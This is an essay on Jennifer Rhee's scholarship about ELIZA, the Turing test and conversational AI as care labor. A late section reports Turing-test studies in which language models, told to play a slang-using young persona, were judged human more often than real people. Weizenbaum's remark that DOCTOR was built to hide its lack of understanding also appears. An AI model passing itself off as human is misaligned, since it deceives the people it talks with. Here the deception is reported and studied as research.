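# Jennifer Rhee on ELIZA, the Turing test and conversational AI as care labor

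## The imitation game and ELIZA, 1950 to 1976

Jennifer Rhee is a scholar of literature and media at Virginia Commonwealth University who studies artificial intelligence research and fiction together. In an essay from about 2010, *Misidentification's Promise*, Rhee argued that mistaking a machine for a person can loosen the category "human." In a 2018 book, *The Robotic Imaginary*, and a 2023 chapter, Rhee argued that conversational machines have been tied from the start to care work and to the low value societies place on the people who do it. Both arguments go back to a game the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 and a conversation program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s.

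### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that answering the question by the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll. The game has three players, a man (A), a woman (B) and a judge (C), who may be of either sex and sits in a separate room. The judge knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them, and at the end must say which is the man and which is the woman. A and B type their answers so that the judge can't identify them by voice. A tries to make the judge choose wrongly, while B tries to help the judge. If the judge asks about hair, A may invent a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. B can insist that she is the woman, but A can type the same thing.

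Turing's new question is whether the judge will go wrong as often when a machine takes A's part. Scholars dispute whether the machine must pass for a woman or just for a human being. The popular "Turing test" assumes the second. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

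That forecast scores the machine by how often people misjudge it. Weizenbaum reasoned similarly before ELIZA existed. David Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum described a program for playing five-in-a-row and remarked that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. Weizenbaum proposed measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by how long they take to catch on.

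### How ELIZA produces a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, published the program's method so that it would no longer seem magical. A user typed a line at a terminal, and the program scanned it from left to right for keywords listed in a small dictionary. The largest dictionary anyone had tried held about fifty keywords. Each keyword could have a rank, and the highest-ranked keyword in the line determined the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply is a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. During the same scan, the program swapped pronouns, turning "my" into "your" and "me" into "you".

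The program then tried the patterns attached to the chosen keyword, one after another, until one fitted the sentence and divided it into numbered parts. Each pattern had its own set of reply templates, made of fixed words and the number of a part to copy in. The program rotated through the templates, so typing the same line twice usually produced two different answers.

The third line of the published dialogue is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." With the script Weizenbaum printed at the end of the article, the program handles it as follows.

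1. "Well" is not a keyword. The scan reaches the comma without having found one, so the program throws away "Well" and the comma.
2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the program replaces it with "your". "Me" becomes "you", but has no patterns of its own and so does not compete. The text now reads "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. The first pattern under "my" requires a family word somewhere after "your". The script marks "mother", "father", "wife" and a few others as family words. "Boyfriend" is not among them, and the pattern fails.
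4. The second pattern accepts any text with "your" in it. Part 3 is whatever follows: "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first template for that pattern is "your" plus part 3, and the program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

The reply is the user's own sentence with two words changed. A reader can easily hear a raised eyebrow in it.

When a line contains no keyword, the program prints either a stock phrase, such as "Please go on", or a stored remark. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program also makes a second reply from the line and stores it. From the boyfriend line it made one that begins "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your" and ends with part 3. Twelve exchanges later the user types only "Bullies." The line has no keyword and a counter happens to be in the right state, so the program prints the oldest remark in its store. This makes it seem like a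 therapist who has been quietly connecting the father, the bullies and the boyfriend.

The reply is so good that Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected it was rigged. Its template is the last of four in the published script, and Millican thought it should have come up first. ELIZAGEN, a website on the program's history, published the charge that Weizenbaum "cheated", along with a reply from the programmer Anthony Hay, who pointed out that the 1966 article describes the choice of template as random. The original code, which had since been found, showed that both were slightly wrong. In *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, Hay reports that the choice depends on a number computed from the last word of the user's line, in this case "here". When other researchers ran the old code with the published script, it produced the "Bullies" reply as printed.

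The code also explains another exchange. "You are not very aggressive," the user types, "but I think you don't want me to notice that." ELIZA responds only to the first half, asking what makes the user think so. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) found that the code treats the word "but" like a comma or a full stop, which the article never mentions. Once the program has a keyword, it deletes everything after the next such mark. It therefore deleted the second half of the user's sentence before it began to compose a reply, though the omission can look like tact or evasion.

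### The program and the script

Everything above about boyfriends and family words belongs to DOCTOR, a script that the ELIZA program loads. The script is a file of keywords, patterns and templates, and ELIZA does the scanning, cutting and filling. With another script the same program produces a different conversation, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German. Berry and colleagues, who have worked through Weizenbaum's papers, also list a mathematics tutor, a script for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital and a parody of Richard Nixon. They count at least five major versions of the program itself.

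People came to confuse the two largely because of how the copies spread, a history that Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) trace in *ELIZA Reanimated*. Weizenbaum's article printed the DOCTOR script but not the program's code. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote an imitation in the language Lisp, and it spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. The original ran on a machine that never joined that network. In 1977 a hobbyists' magazine printed a short version in BASIC, and owners of the first home computers typed it in. For half a century most people who knew ELIZA knew a copy that could only imitate a therapist, and many wrongly believed that Weizenbaum had written the original in Lisp rather than MAD-SLIP, which combined a language called MAD with his own functions for handling lists.

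Jeff Shrager, who had written that BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley found the original printout in the MIT archives in 2021. Lane and colleagues typed in most of the code by hand, wrote replacements for a few missing functions, and had it running on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024. The recovered program is an earlier version than the one in the article. Given the published script, it reproduced the famous dialogue except at two lines, which need features that this version lacks. It also crashes if the user types a number.

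The printout also contained a complete "teaching" mode. A user who types a plus sign gets the reply PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and can then change the script mid-conversation. The article mentions this ability only once, in passing. The ability explains ELIZA's name, which Weizenbaum took from Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* whom a phonetics professor trains to pass for a lady.

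These findings bear on Rhee's claim that ELIZA "was designed to be anthropomorphized", meaning that Weizenbaum built it so that people would treat it as human. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation and on how people interpret and misinterpret each other. Rhee's claim is too strong for ELIZA as a whole, but it fits the DOCTOR script rather well, since Weizenbaum admitted in 1966 that a principal aim so far had been to conceal the program's lack of understanding. He wanted later versions to show users where the program had failed to understand them.

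### Why a therapist

DOCTOR imitates a Rogerian therapist. The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed this approach, also called client-centered therapy, in the 1940s. The therapist does not direct the conversation, diagnose or advise. The client does most of the talking, and the therapist restates what the client has said, often as a question. Rogers held that people change when someone accepts them and understands them from their own point of view. Restating was a way to check that understanding and to let the client feel it.

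Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for technical rather than therapeutic reasons. A program in 1966 could hold almost no facts about the world, and he needed a kind of conversation that would hide this. The psychiatric interview was one of the few in which a speaker can seem to know "almost nothing of the real world" without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

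The patient's own assumptions make ELIZA seem to understand. Weizenbaum wrote that the speaker attributes background knowledge, insight and reasoning to the partner, and that the sense of being understood may be an illusion with a human partner too. The script helps preserve that illusion at its weakest point, when the user brings up the nature of the conversation. It ranks "computer" and "machine" at 50, far above any other keyword, so the user is likely to read DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU in reply.

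### How people responded

Weizenbaum reported in his 1966 article that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this a striking form of Turing's test. Lane and colleagues go further and describe ELIZA as the first program to embody that test directly. That description seems generous, because Turing's judge compares two candidates and tries to expose one of them, while ELIZA's users had nobody to compare it with. ELIZA also did best when users had been told beforehand to talk as they would to a psychiatrist.

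The better-known stories come from Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Berry and Ciston (2024) reprint the passage about his secretary, who had watched the work for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program". After a few exchanges with DOCTOR, she asked him to leave the room. Another time, Weizenbaum wanted to record people's conversations with the program to study them, and was accused of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He took this as clear evidence that people were addressing the computer as if it were a person, and wrote that even a short exposure to the program could bring on "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

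Such reports gave rise to the term "Eliza effect". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Berry quotes, described the effect in 1995 as a readiness to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of words that computers put together.

It is less certain that the two stories show that effect. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. The terminal printed each session on paper, and in the secretary's case the person looking on was her employer. Both requests show that users were typing things that mattered to them, but not what they believed about the machine. No account of the afternoon by the secretary survives alongside Weizenbaum's. Other evidence is scarce. ELIZAGEN reported in 2024 that the only conversations it knew of between real people and the original program were printouts from a Harvard experiment,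 held in the archive of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel.

### Colby's proposal and Weizenbaum's objection

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had been building computer models of neurosis, saw such programs as a possible treatment. In 1966 he published *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy* with James Watt and John Gilbert, about a similar program. Mental hospitals were short of therapists, and the three estimated that a time-sharing computer, which serves many terminals at once, could handle several hundred patients an hour. They wrote that the program was not ready for clinical use, and that human therapists would keep their jobs but would no longer have to see patients one at a time. They viewed a therapist as someone who takes in information and decides what to say by rules of thumb. If that view is right, there is no obvious reason why a machine should not apply the same rules.

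Weizenbaum rejected that view in the 1976 book. He argued that to help someone with emotional troubles, the helper has to share in the experience of those troubles and understand them through it. DOCTOR parodied one interviewing technique, and Weizenbaum was dismayed that a practising psychiatrist could take this for any part of what happens between therapist and patient.

Weizenbaum granted that computers can make psychiatric judgments, and might even reach "correct" ones in some cases, but he held that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their decisions on grounds that no human being should accept. A 1972 essay had already raised the related worry that if no person is responsible for what the machine says, a patient has no one to argue with.

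The objection is moral, so better programs do not refute it. It is weaker against the practical half of Colby's case, which began from a shortage of staff. On a ward with no therapist, the patient's alternative to the program may be no treatment, and the hospital cannot choose between those two from an account of what a good therapist gives.

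## Rhee's first reading: mistaking machines for people

Rhee published *Misidentification's Promise* in *Postmodern Culture* in about 2010, soon after finishing a doctorate at Duke University. She thinks the Turing test blurs the line between humans and machines, because a game about telling the two apart has to allow for judges who get it wrong. People usually invoke the test to defend that line.

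### From a borrowed word to an unstable category

Rhee's argument begins with Turing's opening question, "Can machines think?" "Think" is a word for something people do, so anyone who asks the question is already describing machines in human terms. Rhee quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who noticed how easily people go from a "machine that thinks" to a "machine who thinks". Rhee treats this shift as a metaphor in Aristotle's sense, a name carried over from one thing to another. She attributes it to the "anthropomorphic imaginary", her term for what leads people to give machines human traits and imagine them as human or humanlike. She also finds this imaginary in AI researchers' definitions of their field. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would take intelligence "if done by men".

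Turing then drops the definitions and lets a judge decide, so success depends on the person asking the questions at least as much as on the machine. The computer scientist Peter Naur complained that this puts humans too much at the center. Rhee agrees that the test centers on humans but sees no harm in that, because the original question was already about them.

In the Turing test, a judge may mistake the machine for a person or the person for a machine. Rhee concludes from this that the categories "human" and "machine" keep changing as people deal with machines. The "promise" of her title is that such mistakes can lead to new kinds of relationship.

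That conclusion needs more support than she gives it. A hunter's decoy can fool a duck without making it any less clear what a duck is, and in Turing's game, too, somebody knows the right answer. Mistaking machines for people would make it less clear what a human is only if being human depended partly on how others respond. Turing held a similar view of intelligence. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites a 1948 report in which he called intelligence an "emotional" concept. Whether we regard something as intelligent, he wrote, depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. On Proudfoot's reading, whether a machine thinks depends partly on the judge's response.

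Turing expected the word "thinking" to stretch to cover machines, but not the word "man", which is the one Rhee's claim is about. In a letter of about June 1951, printed in Gonçalves's *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that any sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. But he added that "one won't make a man that way ever", only "another species of the thinking genus". His 1950 paper also forecast that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

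### A woman or a human being

In the dispute over what the machine has to imitate, it seems clear to Rhee that the machine must pass for a woman, like the man whose part it takes. The philosopher Susan Sterrett, whom Rhee cites, derives a scoring rule from this reading. A man and a machine each play against a woman, and they are compared by how often judges pick them as the woman. AI researchers have tended to leave the woman out, a habit for which Rhee borrows the scholar Warren Sack's phrase "bachelor machine". Naur, for example, called the difference between the sexes a "pseudo issue".

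On the rival reading, the machine only has to pass for a human being. Proudfoot names Jack Copeland, James Moor and Gualtiero Piccinini as its defenders and finds them persuasive. A later passage in Turing's paper supports their reading, because he gives B's part to a man and the machine no longer competes with a woman. Shah and Warwick (2016), in *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scholars who make gender essential to the game have not explained what they mean by gender.

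Gonçalves thinks both camps read the paper too literally. He counts four pairings in it (man and woman, machine and woman, two machines, machine and man) and argues that Turing was varying the conditions of a thought experiment rather than setting rules for a real one. He explains the woman as a reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that sex hormones produce behavior no automaton could share. Jefferson said a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". A game in which a man passes for a woman by typing answers that objection, since the judge receives only text, not hormones. This reading explains why gender is in the game without requiring every machine to imitate a woman, and it fits the shifting text better than the other two, though Rhee's argument about mistakes holds under all three.

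### ELIZA's users and the step from "as if" to "is"

The first of Rhee's three cases is ELIZA. Rhee describes its users as alternating between treating the program "as if" it were human and believing that it "is", much as a theatergoer might go from suspending disbelief to believing. Her main example is Weizenbaum's secretary. Because the secretary knew that DOCTOR was a program, Rhee calls her request for privacy "willful misidentification". In her view, even a momentary step from "as if" to "is" makes new forms of intimacy possible. A note cites Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, in which McCorduck recalls her embarrassment at watching a respected computer scientist confide personal worries to Colby's version of the program, even though the scientist knew what it was.

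Both stories illustrate "as if", and neither contains any sign of "is". Weizenbaum's remark that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human is better evidence of real belief, but their mistake was not willful. Rhee needs examples of people who know what the machine is and also believe otherwise, and no surviving account of ELIZA's users clearly describes such a person.

Rhee's claim that ELIZA "was designed to be anthropomorphized" is more accurate. Weizenbaum counted on users to assume that a therapist had reasons for asking, but he did not build the script to win their affection. In 1976 he wrote that he had been "startled" by how quickly and deeply people became involved with it. Rhee's phrase covers both that assumption and the unexpected attachment.

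*Beyond humanism (2024)*, an article by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, argues that ELIZA's users were curious about the program, not deluded, and may well have enjoyed it. It says Weizenbaum was too alarmed to find out what they were getting from it. The article compares these users with Julie, a woman in Tennessee who was lonely and depressed when she began talking to Navi, a character she had created in the companion app Replika. Julie told a podcast that she knew "he didn't exist when my phone was off". When the speech software lagged, she joked that Navi was overcome with emotion. About two years later she hardly used the app.

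Julie shows that someone can grow attached to a program without being mistaken about it. But she is one user of a much later program, and the article has no more testimony from ELIZA's users than Weizenbaum had. Her case is still awkward for Rhee, because Julie had the kind of relationship Rhee hopes for and never went from "as if" to "is".

### Helen's exam

Rhee's second case is *Galatea 2.2*, a 1995 novel by Richard Powers. Its title refers to the statue that comes to life in the myth of Pygmalion. The narrator is also a novelist called Richard Powers. He arrives at a university called U. after his relationship with a woman called C. ends, and finds that he can't write. He joins Philip Lentz, a neural network researcher, in building a network that can take the master's exam in English literature. A graduate student will take the same exam, and a judge will decide whose answer is more human.

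Richard trains the network by reading aloud to it. It goes through versions A to H, each more capable than the last, and he names the final one Helen. During a bomb scare he panics about her, although the program runs on so many machines that there is nothing he could carry out of the building. He insists that she is conscious, but Lentz tells him, "You've been supplying all the anthro, my friend." Later another scientist, Diana Hartrick, asks whether he really thought the bet was about the machine, and Richard realizes that he was the subject of the experiment, which was "about teaching a human to tell". Rhee calls this the "Richard test", a test of whether a man who understands how the machine works will come to believe in it anyway.

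The exam question is two lines from Shakespeare's *The Tempest* about an island full of sounds that "give delight, and hurt not". The student, A., with whom Richard is infatuated, writes a brilliant New Historicist essay, which reads the lines through the politics and culture of their time. Helen writes a few sentences. She tells them that humans are the ones who can hear such music, and that she has never felt at home in what she calls "an awful place to be dropped down halfway". She adds a goodbye taken from one of C.'s letters and shuts herself down. The judge picks A.'s essay over Helen's answer.

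Rhee discusses two critics, Matt Silva and Kathleen Fitzpatrick, who think the ending is a victory for humanism, here the belief in a universal human nature that can reach truth and beauty. They disagree about which contestant is the posthuman, the figure who leaves that belief behind. Silva thinks it is Helen, and argues that her death cures Richard's writer's block and restores his humanism. Fitzpatrick thinks it is A., whose essay dismisses any hope of transcendence, and sees Helen as the humanist. In her reading, humanism wins twice, because a human writes the better exam and Helen, a machine, assures readers that being human is worth longing for.

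Rhee replies that the victory looks doubtful if the more human of the two answers came from the machine. A humanism that honors Helen's answer has to honor it in something that isn't human, and at that point, Rhee writes, the humanism "gets away from" Powers. She builds on the critic N. Katherine Hayles's observation that the women Richard loves have a period after their initials, as in "C." and "A.", while the versions of the network have none. As Helen shuts down, Richard calls her "H.", with the period. By the novel's own notation he now counts her as a person, and so passes his own test even though Helen has failed hers.

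The period is good evidence about Richard but weaker evidence that the category "human" has changed. Richard counts Helen as human because she is homesick and longs for music, which is a very traditional standard of humanity. He includes her without changing the criteria, and that is closer to Fitzpatrick's reading than Rhee allows.

### A statue that takes commands

In the third case, nobody mistakes anything for a person. Emily Short's *Galatea* (2000) is a work of interactive fiction, a story the player moves forward by typing commands. A visitor to an art gallery comes upon a statue in green silk, alone on a pedestal. The statue balls her hand into a fist and speaks. The conversation can end in many ways, depending on what the player types.

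The player speaks to Galatea only through the visitor. To find out about the placard by the pedestal, the player types "ask about placard", and the program turns this into dialogue: "Tell me what the placard says," you say. Galatea answers that she can't read it from where she is and isn't allowed to get down. The program also tells the player what the visitor sees, does and even thinks. If the player asks about something it has no entry for, such as ELIZA, the program displays "You can't form your question into words." The missing entry makes the visitor seem tongue-tied, whereas in DOCTOR the program's lack of knowledge passes for a therapist's reserve.

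The critic Mark Marino wrote that people used to chatting in full sentences will feel constrained by such commands, and Rhee argues that this constraint draws them in. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of digital media, had observed that the Eliza effect tends to break down once users run into a program's limits and start to work out its rules. In *Galatea* the limits are visible from the first command, so players have no illusion to lose. Seeing a command come back as speech is slightly jarring, and this reminds players that they are inside the story, where they and the program together determine what happens.

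Rhee describes her own experience of the piece and cites no other players, but her account of why the clumsy commands work is convincing. It fits awkwardly with the title *Misidentification's Promise*, because if players can feel close to Galatea while knowing exactly what she is, the closeness does not come from misidentification.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until the likeness is almost complete and the warmth gives way to unease or disgust. This dip is the "uncanny valley". Turing had expected something similar, writing for a 1951 broadcast that Gonçalves quotes that human-shaped machines would have something like "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

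In a note to her essay, Rhee applies the idea to ELIZA, suggesting that Weizenbaum's shock and McCorduck's embarrassment came from crossing into the valley as they watched someone treat a machine as a person. She argues that engineers who design humanoid machines so that nobody ever feels this way preserve an artificial border and make it look natural. The comparison is loose, because Mori was concerned with how a robot looks to the person facing it, while Weizenbaum and McCorduck were uneasy about what another person was doing at a terminal.

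Fourteen years later, Rhee put the uncanny valley to better use. In the Wexner Center for the Arts' *Jennifer Rhee and Katherine Behar in Conversation* (2024), a transcript of a public event that November, she describes the valley as an index of what a society considers a normal human. People can then take their unease as a sign that "our definition of the human is too narrow" and that they should widen it. She points out that Mori's theory centered on an imagined encounter with a prosthetic hand. The person wearing the hand is human, so a theory that treats the reaction to that hand as a reaction to a failed imitation has a prejudice about disabled bodies built into it.

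The hand is a strong example, but not all unease works this way. People may recoil from a robot because it reminds them of a corpse, without thinking any less of anyone alive. Behar, an artist, supplied further support from Leslie Bow's book *Racist Love*, which discusses lifelike sex robots made to look like Asian women. Bow argues that the robots' blank faces make them more convincing, not less, to someone who believes that Asians are stoic. If that is right, the position of the uncanny valley depends partly on whom the viewer is picturing. Between 2010 and 2024, Rhee's focus shifted from machines that people might accept as human to people who are excluded from that category.

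### Judges who pick the machine

When Rhee wrote the essay, no program had fooled half the judges at the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. Judges now mistake programs for people often enough to test her thesis. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human contestant. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the language models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later round with 205 new participants, conversations lasted 15 minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired.

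| Machine | Judged to be the human, 5 minutes | Judged to be the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A judge who picked GPT-4.5 as the human was also calling a real person the machine, so judges made this mistake in almost three games out of four. Judges also mistake people for machines when they talk to only one partner. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which used that format, judges identified real people as human only 67 percent of the time.

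One experiment had the opposite result. Turing's standard for the machine was the man-woman game, and his 70 percent figure was a separate prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) therefore staged both that game and a human-machine game in a laboratory, with no time limit. Judges spotted GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37, no better than guessing. By Rhee's reasoning, this makes "man" and "woman" look much less stable than "human" and "machine".

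Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes, but the evidence for this is weak. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right in their own data, and GPT-5 did well over 15 minutes. Their different result is more likely due to the model and its instructions. They used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences. Speech is still harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly.

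The judges' reasons give some support to Rhee's view that such mistakes loosen the category "human", since they suggest that its contents have shifted. Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61 percent and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Judges most often explained their choice by the way a contestant wrote, typos included, or by how the conversation flowed. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges who chose someone for not knowing something were unusually likely to be right. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. Machines have become good at what once seemed distinctively human, and people now look for other signs that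 someone is human.

The openness Rhee hoped for is harder to find. Jones and Bergen borrow the phrase "counterfeit people" for machines that pass, which assumes a difference between real people and imitations. Jones advises people to be less confident that a stranger online is human. According to *RogueAI* (2026), language models routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence, because fluent text is no longer rare enough to indicate a mind. People have responded to their mistakes by trusting the evidence less, but they still distinguish between humans and machines. The experiments can't settle whether these mistakes make people more open, since they record whom the judges picked and not whether being wrong changed anyone's idea of a human being.

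They fit Rhee's 2024 view of the uncanny valley better than her original thesis. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each contestant with their own mental model of a human, so a machine that matches the model can beat a person who doesn't. They also looked for effects of age, gender and experience with chatbots on how accurately people judged, and found none that held across the two groups in the five-minute games. That analysis doesn't show whether such traits affect who gets called a machine, which is what matters for Rhee's claim about exclusion.

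The 2010 essay gives no account of labor. It treats therapy as a style of conversation and does not mention the people who do it for a living. Rhee's reading of the scene with Weizenbaum's secretary does not draw on the fact that she was his employee. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, treat the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person, including in the parts of a job that consist of short conversations.

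## Conversational AI as care labor: Rhee's work from 2018 to 2024

Labor, which the 2010 essay left out, is the main subject of Rhee's *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018). Rhee argues that humanizing machines and dehumanizing people go together. Anyone who builds a humanlike machine has to decide which traits are human, and tends to pick familiar ones. People who lack those traits, or show them differently, then look less human. Rhee calls the shared picture of robots in technology and culture the "robotic imaginary," and asks of it, "Who gets humanized, and how? Who gets dehumanized, and why?" (quoted in Leah Horgan's review of the book).

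Emotion recognition is the simplest example of a narrow idea of the human doing direct harm. Vincent Mosco, a sociologist who reviewed the book for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), describes security systems that look for possible terrorists by their expressions. These systems assume that people everywhere show feelings in the same way, so a traveler who shows them differently can look like a threat. Rhee describes a less direct harm in care work, where a machine adopts the manner of a caring person and the people who do such work are overlooked.

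### Care without a caregiver

The book's first chapter is called "Caring: Care Labor, Conversational Artificial Intelligence, and Disembodied Women." Mosco quotes its central claim, that AI and care labor "have been entangled since AI's earliest days." Care labor is the work of looking after other people's bodily and emotional needs. Women do most of it, and much of it is unpaid work at home that national accounts don't include. The economists Suh and Folbre estimated in 2016 that counting unpaid childcare would raise US GDP by 43 percent. When people expect mothers and daughters to do this work for free, they easily see it as a natural disposition instead of a skill.

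Schwiter (2025) explains in *Care and the Future of Work* that families buy care because adults are under growing pressure to hold full-time jobs and public services have mostly not filled the gap this leaves at home. The people they hire are mostly women and migrants in insecure jobs. A caregiver can also listen to only one person at a time, a limit that Colby had wanted a computer to remove.

Josh Grant-Young, who reviewed *The Robotic Imaginary* for the journal *Alternate Routes*, reports that Rhee traces the connection between AI and care back to Turing's 1950 paper. The imitation game is a poor example of care, since the judge is trying to identify someone and doesn't need comfort. Turing's proposal to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it comes closer, though there the machine receives the care. ELIZA is a firmer starting point because its users got something like a therapist's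 attention without a therapist. Similarly, in *Galatea 2.2*, Helen, a network with no body, keeps Richard company.

Rhee's third example is Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). Theodore Twombly lives in a near-future Los Angeles and works for a company that writes heartfelt personal letters on behalf of its customers. He is lonely and keeps putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys a new operating system that calls itself Samantha and speaks to him through an earpiece in Scarlett Johansson's voice. Samantha sorts his email, proofreads his letters and talks him into going on a date. The date goes badly, and he and Samantha fall in love.

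Samantha is troubled by having no body and arranges for a young woman called Isabella to stand in for her. Isabella wears a tiny camera and stays silent while Samantha speaks, but Theodore can't go through with it. He later learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 others while talking to him, and is in love with 641 of them. Eventually all the operating systems leave for somewhere humans can't follow. Theodore writes an apology to his ex-wife and goes up to the roof with his friend Amy, whose own operating system has also left.

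Samantha does the work of a secretary, an editor, a counselor and a girlfriend, and Theodore never has to think about her wages or whether she is tired. Mosco sees a common theme in ELIZA, Helen and Samantha: care labor loses value, and the people who do it are debased or disappear. According to *Exploring the Human(ities) through Dehumanizing Robotic Imaginaries*, a review in the journal *Management Learning*, Rhee uses the novel and the film to challenge the portrayal of women's care as "something that machines can provide better than humans."

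*Her* already contains much of that challenge. Theodore's own job is hidden care work, because the people who open his letters read affection that a stranger composed. Isabella is the only substitute caregiver with a body, and Samantha assures Theodore that no money is involved. Like Helen, Samantha gives a man devoted attention until she has had enough and leaves, so neither story makes the arrangement look appealing.

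Hester (2017), in *Technology Becomes Her*, describes a General Telephone advertisement from 1962, before ELIZA, in which an executive gives his answering set a bouquet of roses. The line above the picture reads "He's in love with his Electronic Secretary." Hester argues that digital assistants continue this history and that companies are now passing parts of "women's work" to machines.

### Whose speech sounds human

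In 2010 Rhee welcomed the judge's role in the Turing test, because a judge who can be wrong makes the category "human" less secure. Her 2018 book treats that role as a problem. In the summary given by *Exploring the Human(ities)*, the outcome depends on what the judge expects a human answer to sound like, and those expectations involve gender and race, so a person who talks in an unexpected way can fail.

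Sarah Dillon, in *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, finds a similar test in the play that gave ELIZA its name. In Shaw's *Pygmalion* (1913), the phonetics professor Henry Higgins trains Eliza Doolittle to win a bet. When his friend Pickering asks whether the girl has feelings, Higgins replies that she has none "that we need bother about." He thinks the difficulty is her grammar. By the time he wins the bet, Eliza is also keeping track of his appointments and fetching his slippers. He calls her "this thing" he has created.

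Eliza comes to understand her position better than Higgins does. She says that what makes someone a lady and not a flower girl is "how she's treated," whatever her own behavior. Near the end she tells Higgins that if he misses her voice he can turn on his gramophone, which has "no feelings to hurt." Half a century before DOCTOR, Shaw had imagined a man who might be content with a woman's voice without the woman herself. Dillon complains that Weizenbaum took from the play only the idea of a pupil whose speech improves.

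Eliza's remark about treatment supports Rhee's account, since Eliza learns to speak like a lady and Higgins still doesn't treat her as an equal. Dillon argues that counting machines as human would be "no progress at all" for the humans whom the category has left out, because the same people would still decide who counts as human. Her conclusion is also an objection to Rhee's 2010 essay.

Rhee extends the argument to the voices companies give their products. According to Mosco, she contrasts Siri and Alexa, which help and soothe in female voices, with IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and came across as an authoritative male expert. Dillon cites broader evidence from experiments and market research, in which people preferred female voices for assistance and trusted male voices more when the computer was supposed to be an authority. Companies that followed such findings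 had a commercial reason to repeat the stereotype.

The claim about race has less evidence behind it. According to Mosco, Rhee argues that when companies want one caring voice for millions of customers, they choose a white one. This is plausible but harder to test than a claim about gender, because listeners may disagree about whether a synthetic voice has a race. If Rhee is right, the choice is striking, because many paid caregivers are migrants and automated care would have the voice of someone unlike many of the people who do this work.

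By the end of 2019, most of the leading assistants offered a male voice, though the default was still usually female. Google had begun naming some voices after colors, and a gender-neutral voice had come out that March. Dillon welcomes these changes but doubts that they go far enough, because an assistant with a neutral voice can take orders as meekly as one with a female voice.

DOCTOR fits this pattern badly. Dillon points out that Weizenbaum's users talked to a program with a woman's name but met it as DOCTOR, which she takes to be male. The patient in the published dialogue is a woman, who tells the program, "You are like my father in some ways." Dillon concludes that Weizenbaum always made the weaker party female, whether ELIZA with her programmer or the patient with DOCTOR. This oversimplifies, because ELIZA was the program and DOCTOR was one script for it, and Weizenbaum called the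 program "it."

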